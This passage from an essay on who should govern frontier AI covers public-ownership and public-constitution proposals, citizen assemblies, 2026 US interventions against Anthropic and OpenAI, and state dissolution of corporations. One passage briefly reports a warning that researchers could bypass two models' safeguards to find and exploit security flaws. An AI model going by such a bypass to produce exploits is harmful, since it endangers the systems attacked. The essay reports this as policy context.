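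The American Action Forum is more concerned about business. It expects companies to use their government directors to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors, and it expects suppliers to win contracts through their relationship with the White House. It also objects that the same owner would have directors on the board of every competitor. American antitrust law generally forbids one person from being a director of two competing firms, because rivals with common directors may stop competing. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating how the companies compete, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the fund's directors have the same goals.

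That is a good objection for ordinary products, but a common owner could be an advantage when training runs are dangerous, since no developer would have to slow down alone. However, the ban on coordination may prevent a joint slowdown. Companies compete in large part on how quickly they improve their models, so a court could well decide that the commission broke the law by voting for a pause at OpenAI and Anthropic at the same time. If Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, his bill needs an exception for safety.

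Public ownership also creates a conflict of interest, because the owners profit from the business they are supposed to restrain. Avi-Yonah recounts that when the government took a stake in the chip maker Intel in 2025, two former officials asked whether policymakers would act "as national stewards or as corporate shareholders". Under Sanders's bill, voters would have the same conflict. Suppose the commission halts a large training run and AI shares fall by a fifth, so that a payment of $1,000 a person drops to $800. People may still prefer safety to $200, especially if they think their lives are at stake, but the commission would have to make that case every time.

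The government could avoid much of this conflict by separating the money from the control. It could hold a golden share that paid nothing, and raise the money for citizens through ordinary taxes. Dario Amodei has suggested taxing AI companies or capital gains if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers. Tax revenue would also fall if the companies slowed down, but no one's yearly payment would depend directly on a share price.

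Ownership by Americans also does little for people elsewhere. The bill's findings state that AI derives its value from "humanity's collective intelligence" and that its wealth "must benefit humanity", but only Americans would receive payments or have any influence over the commissioners, which excludes the Zambian farmer. If the argument about training data justifies paying someone in Ohio whose posts OpenAI used, it also justifies paying a Zambian novelist whose book OpenAI used.

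### A constitution that the public writes

Under Sanders's bill, citizens could influence an AI company only through the officials who choose its directors. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, proposes giving citizens a more direct role in deciding what values models follow. Since the public never authorised the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, he would have the public of each country write its own principles for AI. The law would require or strongly encourage developers to train every frontier model used in that country on those principles.

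Abiri borrows a procedure that some scholars recommend for ordinary constitutions. They call it an hourglass because many people take part at the beginning and end, and few in the middle:

1. The government teaches the public about AI, since most people do not yet know enough to take part.
2. Anyone can offer ideas and objections, at public hearings or online.
3. A small group of experts, policymakers and representatives writes the text, largely in private so that its members can bargain and compromise.
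4. The public debates the draft and approves or rejects it, by referendum or through an elected body.

General principles leave much unsettled, so Abiri would add an AI court. Suppose the constitution forbids discrimination, and a bank's AI system refuses loans to qualified people in minority neighbourhoods more often than to white applicants with similar finances. Those refused could sue. If the court ruled for them, developers would use the case to train later models, which could learn to recognise the same pattern. The court could do little about the model already in use, because retraining it after every judgment would cost too much. Independent auditors would check whether developers had complied, and the government could fine those that had not, or protect compliant ones from some lawsuits.

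Abiri presents the scheme as a thought experiment and leaves two large problems open. Developers sell the same models in many countries and may not want to train one for each. A country with a large market could insist on its own model, but developers might stop serving a small or poor country. In the United States, the scheme could also violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In 1943 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not force schoolchildren to salute the flag, and a company might argue that a compulsory constitution likewise forces it to express the government's views. In the scheme's favor, the Court once upheld a rule that made broadcasters cover public issues fairly, reasoning that the public had a right to hear a range of ideas.

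I think the drafting stage is the weakest part of the design. Whoever writes the text in private has great influence over it, and the people who understand model training best mostly work for the developers. A referendum lets the public reject a draft but not amend it. Abiri's proposal also mainly covers how models behave once they exist, so a country could give every model a good constitution and still leave OpenAI to decide whether the next training run was too dangerous to begin.

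### How much power citizens have had so far

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) ranks experiments in public participation by how much power the company or government hands over, much as engineers rank self-driving cars by how much driving the human hands over. The table applies the ranking to the paper's example, a company's rules on how its AI may try to persuade people.

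| Level | What citizens do | What happens to the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes them |
| L1 | Advise | The company reads the citizens' recommendations and then writes the rules |
| L2 | Write a complete decision | The citizens' rules apply unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance |
| L3 | Make a binding decision | The citizens' rules apply unless they prove unworkable |
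| L4 | Make binding decisions whenever an agreed event occurs | The citizens meet automatically, for example before the company deploys a new model |
| L5 | Also decide when and how citizens should decide | Citizens' bodies control the whole process, with checks on one another |

A higher level is not always better. Citizens who are badly informed or unrepresentative can make a poor decision, and at L3 the company must follow it. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess the quality of the process, whether the company can bind itself, and whether the public trusts the result.

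The best-known experiment is Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, from 2023. A roughly representative group of about 1,000 Americans proposed principles for an AI model and voted on one another's proposals. Anthropic then removed duplicates, slightly reworded the remaining principles and used them to train a research model. It had not promised to adopt any of the principles, but one later went into the training of a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues place the experiment "arguably" at L1. It could have reached L2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how it would accept or reject the results, and L3 if it had promised to adopt them.

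Other developers have tried similar things, but none of these efforts combines representative participants with binding power. OpenAI ran a grant programme called Democratic Inputs to AI, and Google DeepMind had a project called STELA. Meta's Community Forums aim for representative groups of participants, but they only inform the company's decisions, so they also rank at L1. The rulings of Meta's Oversight Board on individual posts bind the company, which puts them at L4, but the board was not designed to represent the public, and its advice on general policy is not binding.

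Ovadya and colleagues think the case for sharing power is strongest when a decision affects outsiders, they cannot reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify consulting them. A dangerous training run meets all three conditions. The 2023 experiment instead covered how a model should behave, and a company can take advice on that without delaying a product. Critics of public participation worry that it would slow AI down and help less democratic countries. Ovadya and colleagues reply that well-designed processes need not be slow, and that people who fear those countries want to protect democracy in the first place. They also think experiments inside companies are useful while governments work out their own rules.

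### Whether a poll or an assembly can confer authority

Polls are the cheapest way to find out what the public thinks. A random sample of 1,000 people is normally accurate to within about three percentage points, so if 70% of such a sample wanted AI to develop more slowly, most of the country almost certainly would too. But the result depends heavily on the question. The same people might answer differently if the pollster asked whether America should slow down while China did not, or whether they would accept a delay to new medicines. Respondents also answer in seconds and face no consequences if they are wrong.

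Even a perfect poll would not give anyone authority. A candidate who leads by 40 points does not take office until people have voted. Polls are still useful evidence about legitimacy. If a company defends a risky decision by arguing that the public would approve, and repeated, fairly worded polls show that the public does not, the company needs a different defence.

An assembly chosen by lot avoids some of these weaknesses, because its members hear evidence, question experts and debate before they decide. But as they learn more, they become less like the public they represent, who have not heard the evidence and might reject the conclusion. The public also did not choose the members and cannot remove them. The same is true of juries, yet most people accept their verdicts, largely because the law sets up juries and limits what they may decide. An assembly could get its authority in the same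 way, if a legislature agreed to be bound by its decisions or a referendum approved its proposals.

An assembly that a company sets up has no such source. If OpenAI promised to obey one, the company would still have chosen the question, and Seth Lazar's objection to Facebook's Oversight Board would apply. The promise could still be valuable, because a company that had legally bound itself to stop a training run if an assembly rejected it would have less power over strangers than OpenAI has now, no matter who proposed the arrangement.

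An assembly deciding on a risk to the whole world would have to be drawn from the whole world. Ovadya and colleagues note that selection by lot can work at any scale, including globally. If organisers drew 1,000 people at random from the world's population, about 40 would be Americans and two or three would be Zambians. The farmer would have the same chance of a seat as Sam Altman, which no legislature gives her. But no world government exists to carry out the assembly's decision, so the countries where the developers are based would have to agree by treaty to obey it. The assembly might also approve the training run. Many of its members would be poor, with more to gain from cheap medicine and better seed than most Californians, and they might reasonably accept a risk that the farmer would refuse.

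## Whether governments would decide better than companies

Until a treaty gives a world assembly power over frontier AI, the US government is the most likely alternative to OpenAI or Anthropic as the decision-maker. Supporters of licensing and public ownership assume that elected governments are more accountable than companies. That assumption can be tested against 2026, when the Trump administration repeatedly intervened in what developers could sell and to whom, although Congress had passed no law on frontier models. The administration did not always push for caution. In February it wanted Anthropic to remove limits on Claude, and in June it wanted two of Anthropic's models off the market.

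### Anthropic and the Defense Department

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These bans were only contract terms. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model.

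On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The first threat implied that the company was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential to national security. Amodei refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials produced after two of the three actions it was meant to justify.

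The department relied on two procurement statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and the Fifth by denying it a hearing beforehand. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin wrote that the department could choose any supplier, but that the broader penalties were illegal. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

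Challenges under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April that court refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 the court upheld the label by two votes to one.

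The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as intended. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority did not require a bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, so it could train Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered lawful and necessary. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, noted that the statute lists "manipulate" with words such as "sabotage", and thought the word covered deception, not restrictions that a contractor states openly. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

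The government therefore lost under one statute and won under a broader one. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The request was still pending in November. Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

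The department's best argument is about who should decide how the military uses its tools. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, says that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical AI should not keep control over lawful military uses. Amodei accepted part of this, writing in February that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The disagreement is over whether refusing to sell a product for one purpose amounts to making such a decision. It hardly does when other suppliers are willing, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many. But if all three leading American developers refused together, they would come much closer to vetoing defense policy.

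### The June order and the withdrawal of two models

On June 2 Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Because the order only asked for cooperation, developers had nothing to appeal. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, called the approach "underwhelming" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Washington wants to scrutinize the AI industry*). Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, worried instead that the order gave officials wide discretion while avoiding the public rulemaking and court supervision that usually limit it.

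Ten days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models. The rule applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg obtained a copy four days later. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown security flaws and write code to exploit them. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed official gave another reason: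 Anthropic had been unwilling to address the problem and had lost the administration's trust.

The legal basis was weak. Lutnick used export law, which controls sending sensitive technology abroad and releasing it to foreigners in the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that users receive the technology when a model answers their questions, because they never see its weights or code. The Commerce Department had advised companies since 2009 that remote use of software is generally not an export. One of the two provisions in the letter concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet the letter covered foreigners from every country. The department could answer that a foreign laboratory can partly copy a model by asking it enough questions. But a bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access,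 which suggests that it lacked that power.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other department had to approve such a letter. S&P Global (2026) reports that he cited the department's CAISI as the source of the government's risk assessments. Kessler also said developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary order.

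Challenging the controls in court would have been difficult because the export control statute exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary law on judicial review. A challenger mainly has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on June 23. Lutnick exempted selected users of Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls completely in a letter of June 30 (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic restored the models on July 1. Negotiation had ended the controls after 18 days, much less time than a lawsuit usually takes.

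Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the letter was wise, because most of the evidence about the flaw remained private. Bullock leaves that question open but objects to the method. The government was apparently caught by surprise and used powers that were not designed for AI, and the company had no chance to respond first. Anthropic took a similar view. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute.

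### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI limited the release of its next model without being ordered to. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch until the government asked it to wait. Officials cited no statute and issued no decision that a court could review. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two models. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

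The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both call the result a de facto licensing system. Unlike the licensing bills in Congress, it has no published test for developers to pass.

In early August, the administration reportedly finished the testing framework that the June order called for, but kept it secret. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the public does not know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Several senators had asked for information about the framework, but in November The Information reported that the administration was still withholding it (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

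### The September 29 pledge

By late September the administration had gone back to trusting the companies. About 20 executives and investors attended a lunch at the White House, among them Amodei, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai. Trump and the heads of the largest companies signed a "morally binding" commitment there. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes an excerpt released by the White House, which encourages each company to adopt internal controls during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and hire an outside auditor who reports to an independent committee. Zuckerberg explained that this committee would be the company's own board.

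The pledge has no basis in statute, and no public authority receives the auditors' reports. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that broke the pledge but did not say what they would be. Trump suggested a ten-person committee to oversee the industry but did not say who would serve on it or what powers it would have. OpenAI's halt in training was still in effect on the day of the lunch, and the pledge left the decision to end it to OpenAI.

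| Intervention | Who decided | Legal basis | Published reasons | Chance of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain risk labels | Hegseth | Two procurement statutes | Short memorandum, made public through litigation | Two courts, with opposite results |
| June 2 order | Trump | Presidential direction of agencies | The order itself | Little to challenge, since cooperation was voluntary |
| Export controls | Lutnick | Export control law, used in a new way | No official explanation with the letter, which leaked | Narrow grounds; controls ended after 18 days |
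| GPT-5.6 limit | OpenAI, at the government's request | None cited | OpenAI's statements | None, because there was no order |
| Testing framework | The administration | June 2 order | None | Very hard while the text is secret |
| White House pledge | Company heads and Trump | None | Excerpt | None needed; nothing is enforceable |

### Public checks and their limits

The evidence for government is strongest where officials acted formally. Because Hegseth used a statute, Anthropic could take him to court, obtain the internal record and show a judge how thin it was. Because of Lutnick's letter, Kessler appeared before a House committee, where members of both parties questioned how his bureau worked. A group of House members had already demanded answers in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). No outsider could have forced OpenAI to produce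 its internal emails about restarting training in September merely because the decision endangered other people.

But these checks were slow. Anthropic waited six months for its victory in California and almost seven for its defeat in Washington. The Pentagon had ordered Claude removed from its systems within 180 days of March 6, a deadline that passed three weeks before the appeals court ruled. Anthropic could afford to fight for that long, but a small developer might have agreed to any terms. The courts had no role in the decision about GPT-5.6 because OpenAI complied with a request.

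Elections are slower still and much less precise. Voters cannot remove Hegseth or Lutnick, who hold appointed posts, and Trump cannot run for president again. The midterms in November let voters change Congress, but someone who disliked the June letter and liked the administration's tax policy had only one vote to express both opinions. Even so, OpenAI's critics cannot vote out its board, whereas voters can elect a new majority in Congress, which can hold hearings and pass laws.

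Political favouritism is also hard to detect when officials use their discretion in secret. The Center for American Progress imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" with early access to a model before an election, while refusing the Democrats. It also imagines a president approving a model from a company his family has invested in and delaying a rival's. Neither is known to have happened. But Lin found that the administration had retaliated against a critic, and under an unpublished framework the public could not tell retaliation from an honest safety judgment.

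The danger of a state controlling the strongest AI goes beyond favouritism, because a state also has police, prisons and an army. A government that wants to watch millions of people has needed thousands of officials to read files and follow suspects, and some of them may refuse or talk to journalists. AI could do much of that work, so the government would need far fewer people to cooperate. In January Amodei published an essay warning of "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and a month later the Pentagon demanded that his company drop its ban on mass surveillance. The department said it wanted only lawful uses, but some of the surveillance Amodei feared was legal.

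Supporters of public ownership can answer that a company could also abuse the strongest AI, and would not have to obey the Bill of Rights. That is a good reason not to leave companies unchecked, but it does not justify giving an official their power on top of the state's. On the evidence of 2026, government was more accountable than a company when it acted under a statute and could be challenged in court. When it used private letters, requests and secret criteria, it was about as unaccountable as the companies and had more ways to hurt people who resisted.

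The US government also served its own citizens first. Lutnick's letter was aimed only at foreigners, and the first exemptions for Mythos 5 went to selected American organisations. If the model was dangerous, withdrawing it may have protected the Zambian farmer too, but no one in the process had a duty to consider her.

### Money from the industry

Moving decisions from companies to government would achieve little if the companies could buy the government's decisions. Zeballos-Roig reported that, as of June 2026, the AI industry planned to spend at least $265 million on the midterm elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not give money to candidates. This figure is a plan from five months before the vote, so it doesn't measure what the groups spent or whether their candidates won.

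The AI industry's political money has gone to both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, whose early backers included Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposes strict state AI laws. In 2025 it chose its first target, Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. A well-funded campaign against one legislator can frighten others even if the target wins. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards. That may lead to better laws, but Anthropic would still have helped to choose the people who regulate it.

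The developers spend far less on lobbying than on elections. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since opened offices in Washington. Spending totals also don't measure the value of executives' personal access to officials. Görgen notes that Amodei dined alone with Trump two days before the White House lunch, and the next day brought the Senate majority leader, John Thune, suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, had raised concerns about Anthropic's safeguards with the White House before the June 12 letter. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this, though he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

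These ties do not give the companies control over the government. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a super PAC that supports Trump, but OpenAI still had to hold back GPT-5.6. The administration also acted against Anthropic twice, doing the company great harm. But the September pledge required little that the signatories could not have done on their own, and a government that depends on a few companies for both campaign money and military technology has reasons to be lenient with them.

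### Safeguards for government power over models

Published criteria would do most to prevent favouritism, because a developer could check whether officials had held its rivals to the same standard. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for mandatory standards whose enforcement does not depend on "political whims", and for a clearly defined procedure for restricting or pausing a model. The government could keep the exact test questions secret, since publishing them would help developers train for the test and might help attackers. But criteria can be too vague to constrain anyone. For example, a rule against "unacceptable national security risk" would have permitted almost everything officials did in June.

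The Center for American Progress would require disclosure no matter which legal power officials relied on. Published criteria alone would not address the GPT-5.6 case, but this rule would if it also covered requests. Officials could still ask a developer to wait, but Congress and the public would learn who had asked and why.

Judicial review would let a developer challenge a decision based on bad evidence or a grudge. How well this works depends on the statute the judges apply, as Anthropic found when the D.C. Circuit read the word "manipulate" broadly. A new law would need a narrow definition of danger and a quick hearing, with the burden of proof on the government. ARI's 72-hour limit on emergency orders would make delay a problem for the government rather than the developer. But the limit would also force judges to assess technical and perhaps classified evidence within days, and they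 might defer to the officials.

Free speech law offers a model for such a procedure. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but would build First Amendment protections into any system that licenses them. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must promptly either license a film or go to court and prove that the film is not protected speech. Similar rules for AI would make it harder for officials to delay a model indefinitely while privately demanding changes to its political answers.

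A congressional override would deal with a president who restricts or favours developers for political reasons while staying within the letter of the law, but it would be hard to design. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision just by voting to do so. It has to pass a law, which the president can veto, so overriding a president who objected would take two-thirds of both chambers. Congress could avoid this by making every restriction expire after, say, 90 days unless it voted for an extension. The president would then need Congress's support to keep a model off the market, but a dangerous model could also return because Congress was deadlocked or in recess.

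## How courts and states dissolve corporations against their will

In 2026 the Trump administration restricted what Anthropic and OpenAI could sell and to whom, but it never threatened to dissolve either company. American states have an older power, under which a state's attorney general can ask a court to dissolve a corporation for abusing the charter the state gave it. Attorneys general occasionally use this power against shell companies and dishonest charities, but almost never against a large operating business.

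The power to dissolve corporations belongs mainly to the states because they charter all American corporations except national banks and a few others with federal charters. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, but they and Google's parent, Alphabet, are chartered in Delaware. California could try to stop them from doing business in the state, but under existing law only Delaware could sue to revoke their charters.

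### The charter as a conditional grant

Until the nineteenth century, people who wanted to form a corporation usually had to ask a king or a legislature for a charter. The charter named a purpose, such as running a college or building a canal, and gave the members privileges that ordinary business partners did not have. Lawyers reasoned that the government had granted these privileges for the public's benefit and could take them back from a corporation that broke the charter's terms.

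It did so through quo warranto (Latin for "by what warrant"), a lawsuit in which the state requires a corporation to justify its use of its powers. English kings had used the procedure since the thirteenth century against barons who claimed the right to hold private courts and collect tolls. In 1683 Charles II used it to take away the charter of the City of London. His lawyers cited unlawful market tolls and a petition criticising the king, but he acted mainly because the city kept electing his opponents. Parliament restored the charter in 1690. Judge Lin's finding that the Defense Department had retaliated against Anthropic suggests that a government today might also use its power over a corporation to punish opposition.

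American law put some limits on this power. In the *Dartmouth College* case of 1819, the Supreme Court treated a charter as a contract that a state legislature could not rewrite on its own. But a corporation can also break that contract. In *Cosmopolitan Club v. Virginia* (1908), the Court held that a state could revoke a charter for misuse, through proper court proceedings, without violating the contract. It also rejected the club's claim that its charter let it ignore liquor laws passed later. An AI company therefore could not claim that its charter exempts it from a safety law passed after its founding.

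Some legal scholars think this theory is out of date. Because incorporation is now a formality, they see the corporation as essentially a contract among investors, managers and lenders, with the state as little more than a registrar. On that view, dissolution is a punishment like any other, rather than the state taking back something it gave. But a stranger whom the company injures never signed that contract, so the limited liability that prevents the stranger from collecting from the shareholders has to come from the state.

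### The sugar and oil trusts

Late in the nineteenth century, states used charter law against trusts, in which the owners of competing companies handed their shares to a single board. The leading case concerned the North River Sugar Refining Company, a New York refinery whose stockholders voted unanimously in April 1887 to join a combination with other refineries. In November they resolved to withdraw, but three weeks later they agreed to sell all their shares to a member of the combination for $325,000. The shares then went to the trust's board of eleven, which stopped the refinery from making sugar to reduce the supply on the market.

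New York sued to dissolve the company. The company's lawyers argued that the stockholders had joined the trust, while the corporation, as a separate legal person, had done nothing. In *People v. North River Sugar Refining Co* (1890), Judge Finch thought this took a useful fiction too far. He wrote that the state had given the charter to "the acting and living men", and that when all of them acted together, the corporation had acted.

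Finch called dissolution "corporate death" and required "clear and abundant reason" for it. The state had to show that the corporation had committed "some sin against the law of its being", meaning that it had exceeded or abused its powers, and that this had harmed the public or tended to. A technical breach or a quarrel among private parties was not enough, but a serious threat to the public could be, even before anyone had suffered harm.

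The refinery failed the test because it had given up its independence to an outside board that had no obligations to the state. Finch expressly declined to decide the wider question of monopoly. The court dissolved the company, but the people behind the trust formed a single New Jersey corporation in 1891, which soon controlled nearly all American sugar refining.

Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, brought a similar suit against the Standard Oil Company of Ohio. Observatory's *The Breaking Up of the Trust*, a chapter from Ida Tarbell's history of Standard Oil, recounts how the political boss Marcus Hanna and others tried to persuade Watson to drop it. He persisted and won on most points. The owners had transferred 34,993 of the company's 35,000 shares to nine trustees, who ran the company for the benefit of the whole trust. In *State v. Standard Oil Co* (1892), Judge Minshall held that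 the company had no power to join such an agreement. Standard Oil's defenders argued that the trust had made oil cheaper and better. Minshall replied that the legal test was what monopolies usually do, and quoted another judge's point that a monopoly can raise its prices at will.

Ohio still failed to dissolve the company. A statute barred any suit to forfeit a charter brought more than five years after the offence, and the trust agreements dated from 1882. Watson argued that the state had not known about them until 1889, but Minshall found no exception for ignorance. A separate clause let the state challenge a power that a corporation had used for less than twenty years, so the court took away only the power to make and carry out the trust agreement. According to *McDonald v. Haggerty*, a later Ohio tax case, the trust then wound up its affairs and organised a new corporation. The break-up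 came only in 1911, under federal antitrust law.

Other states went further. Nebraska dissolved a distilling company in 1890. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order revoking the charter of the "whiskey trust", which had once produced most of the country's spirits (*Distilling & Cattle Feeding Co. v. People ex rel. Moloney*, 1895). The case may be the best American example of a court ending a large business corporation, but the company was already in receivership and another corporation took over its business.

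The practice then faded, mostly because charters changed. New Jersey began letting one corporation own shares in another, so companies could lawfully do much of what New York had forbidden. States competed for incorporation fees by replacing narrow charters with permission to conduct any lawful business. A sugar refiner whose charter covered only sugar could exceed its powers by opening a bank, but a company with a modern charter can hardly exceed its powers except by breaking the law.

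### Who can sue today, and on what grounds

States still dissolve many companies each year for failing to file reports or pay taxes. Most owners can reverse the dissolution by paying what they owe. Dissolution for wrongdoing is different, and the main statutes governing it are short.

- Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *Revocation or forfeiture of charter; proceedings*, section 284 of title 8, the Court of Chancery can revoke a charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of corporate powers, privileges or franchises. The attorney general has to bring the case. According to the Delaware Code, the court can then appoint receivers to wind the company up, with orders that are fair to its stockholders and creditors. The state cannot sue for nonuse in a corporation's first two years.
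- California, for businesses. Under the California Corporations Code's *Corporations Code section 1801*, the attorney general can sue a corporation that has "seriously offended" against the corporation statutes or "fraudulently abused or usurped" corporate powers. Five years of unpaid state taxes are also a ground, as is anything that another law makes a reason for forfeiture. If the company could correct the fault itself, the attorney general must give it 30 days to start doing so.
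- California, for charities and similar non-profits. The California Corporations Code's *Corporations Code section 6511* has nearly the same terms but adds serious offences against the laws on charitable organisations. Under both sections a private person can complain to the attorney general, and a judge may order partial relief instead of dissolution.
- New York. The New York Business Corporation Law's *Attorney-general's action for judicial dissolution* covers companies that obtained their charters by fraud, exceeded their legal authority, or did business "in a persistently fraudulent or illegal manner". It also covers abuse of power contrary to the state's public policy. Either side can insist on a jury. Under the New York Business Corporation Law's *Judgment or final order of dissolution*, the judge has discretion to refuse, and the public interest is "of paramount importance". The New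 York Not-for-Profit Corporation Law's *Attorney-general's action for judicial dissolution* uses the same language for non-profits.

None of these statutes lets members of the public sue to dissolve a company for endangering them. They can only ask an attorney general to sue, as the consumer group Public Citizen did in *OpenAI's For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise*, invoking section 284 against OpenAI's non-profit. If the attorney general refuses, they usually cannot proceed alone.

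A Delaware forfeiture is also meant to be permanent. A company that lost its charter over unpaid taxes can revive it, but the revival law, as reproduced by Casemine, excludes corporations whose charters a court has revoked under section 284. The exclusion does not stop the same people from forming a new corporation.

### What Delaware judges have required

The words "abuse" and "misuse" are broad, so their meaning depends on the few cases in which judges have applied them. In *Southerland v. Decimo Club*, a 1928 decision reproduced by Counsel Stack, the state complained that a non-profit club was really a business. The club had more than 60,000 members, who each paid $5 a month to an associated trust. The trust put $3 of each payment into a profit-making company, and the club would receive the trust's assets when the trust ended.

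The chancellor saw the arrangement as a way to make money for the members while enjoying the easier rules and lower taxes meant for non-profits. A club could do some business on the side, but profit was one of this club's main purposes. He said that judges are reluctant to pass "a sentence of death" on a corporation but "will not hesitate" in a clear case. The club lost its charter even though nobody had convicted it of a crime.

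The most useful case for an AI developer arose from school desegregation. In September 1954 a high school in Milford, Delaware, admitted eleven Black students. The National Association for the Advancement of White People, a Delaware non-profit, urged white parents to keep their children home, and about two-thirds of the students stayed away. The state's attorney general sued to revoke the group's charter and asked for an immediate order halting all its activities.

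In *Young v. National Ass'n for Advance. of White People* (1954), Vice Chancellor Marvel refused that order. He cited Finch's two questions, but noted that judges are reluctant to decide for themselves what harms the public welfare. In practice, he wrote, they look for "a sustained course of fraud, immorality or violations of statutory law". The group had encouraged parents to break the school attendance law and had exceeded its charter. But the boycott was over and no longer threatened attendance, and Marvel saw no clear fraud in how the group handled its members' dues. He also worried about free speech. He thought that halting all the group's activities before a trial would deprive it of its corporate privileges as completely as a final "death sentence".

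Marvel's decision concerned only a temporary order, so it does not settle what the state would have had to prove at trial. It does show that a corporation can keep operating while the case goes on, even if it has broken its charter and encouraged lawbreaking.

### Attempts since 1998

In September 1998 a coalition of about 30 groups and individuals, led by the law professor Robert Benson, asked California's attorney general to dissolve the oil company Unocal. Their petition, more than 100 pages long, accused the company of polluting California and benefiting from forced labour on a gas pipeline in Burma, among other things. Attorney General Dan Lungren rejected it within days in a brief letter, and his successor also declined to sue, so no judge considered whether the accusations met the legal test. Burmese villagers had separately sued Unocal for damages, and the company settled with them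 in 2005, the year Chevron bought it.

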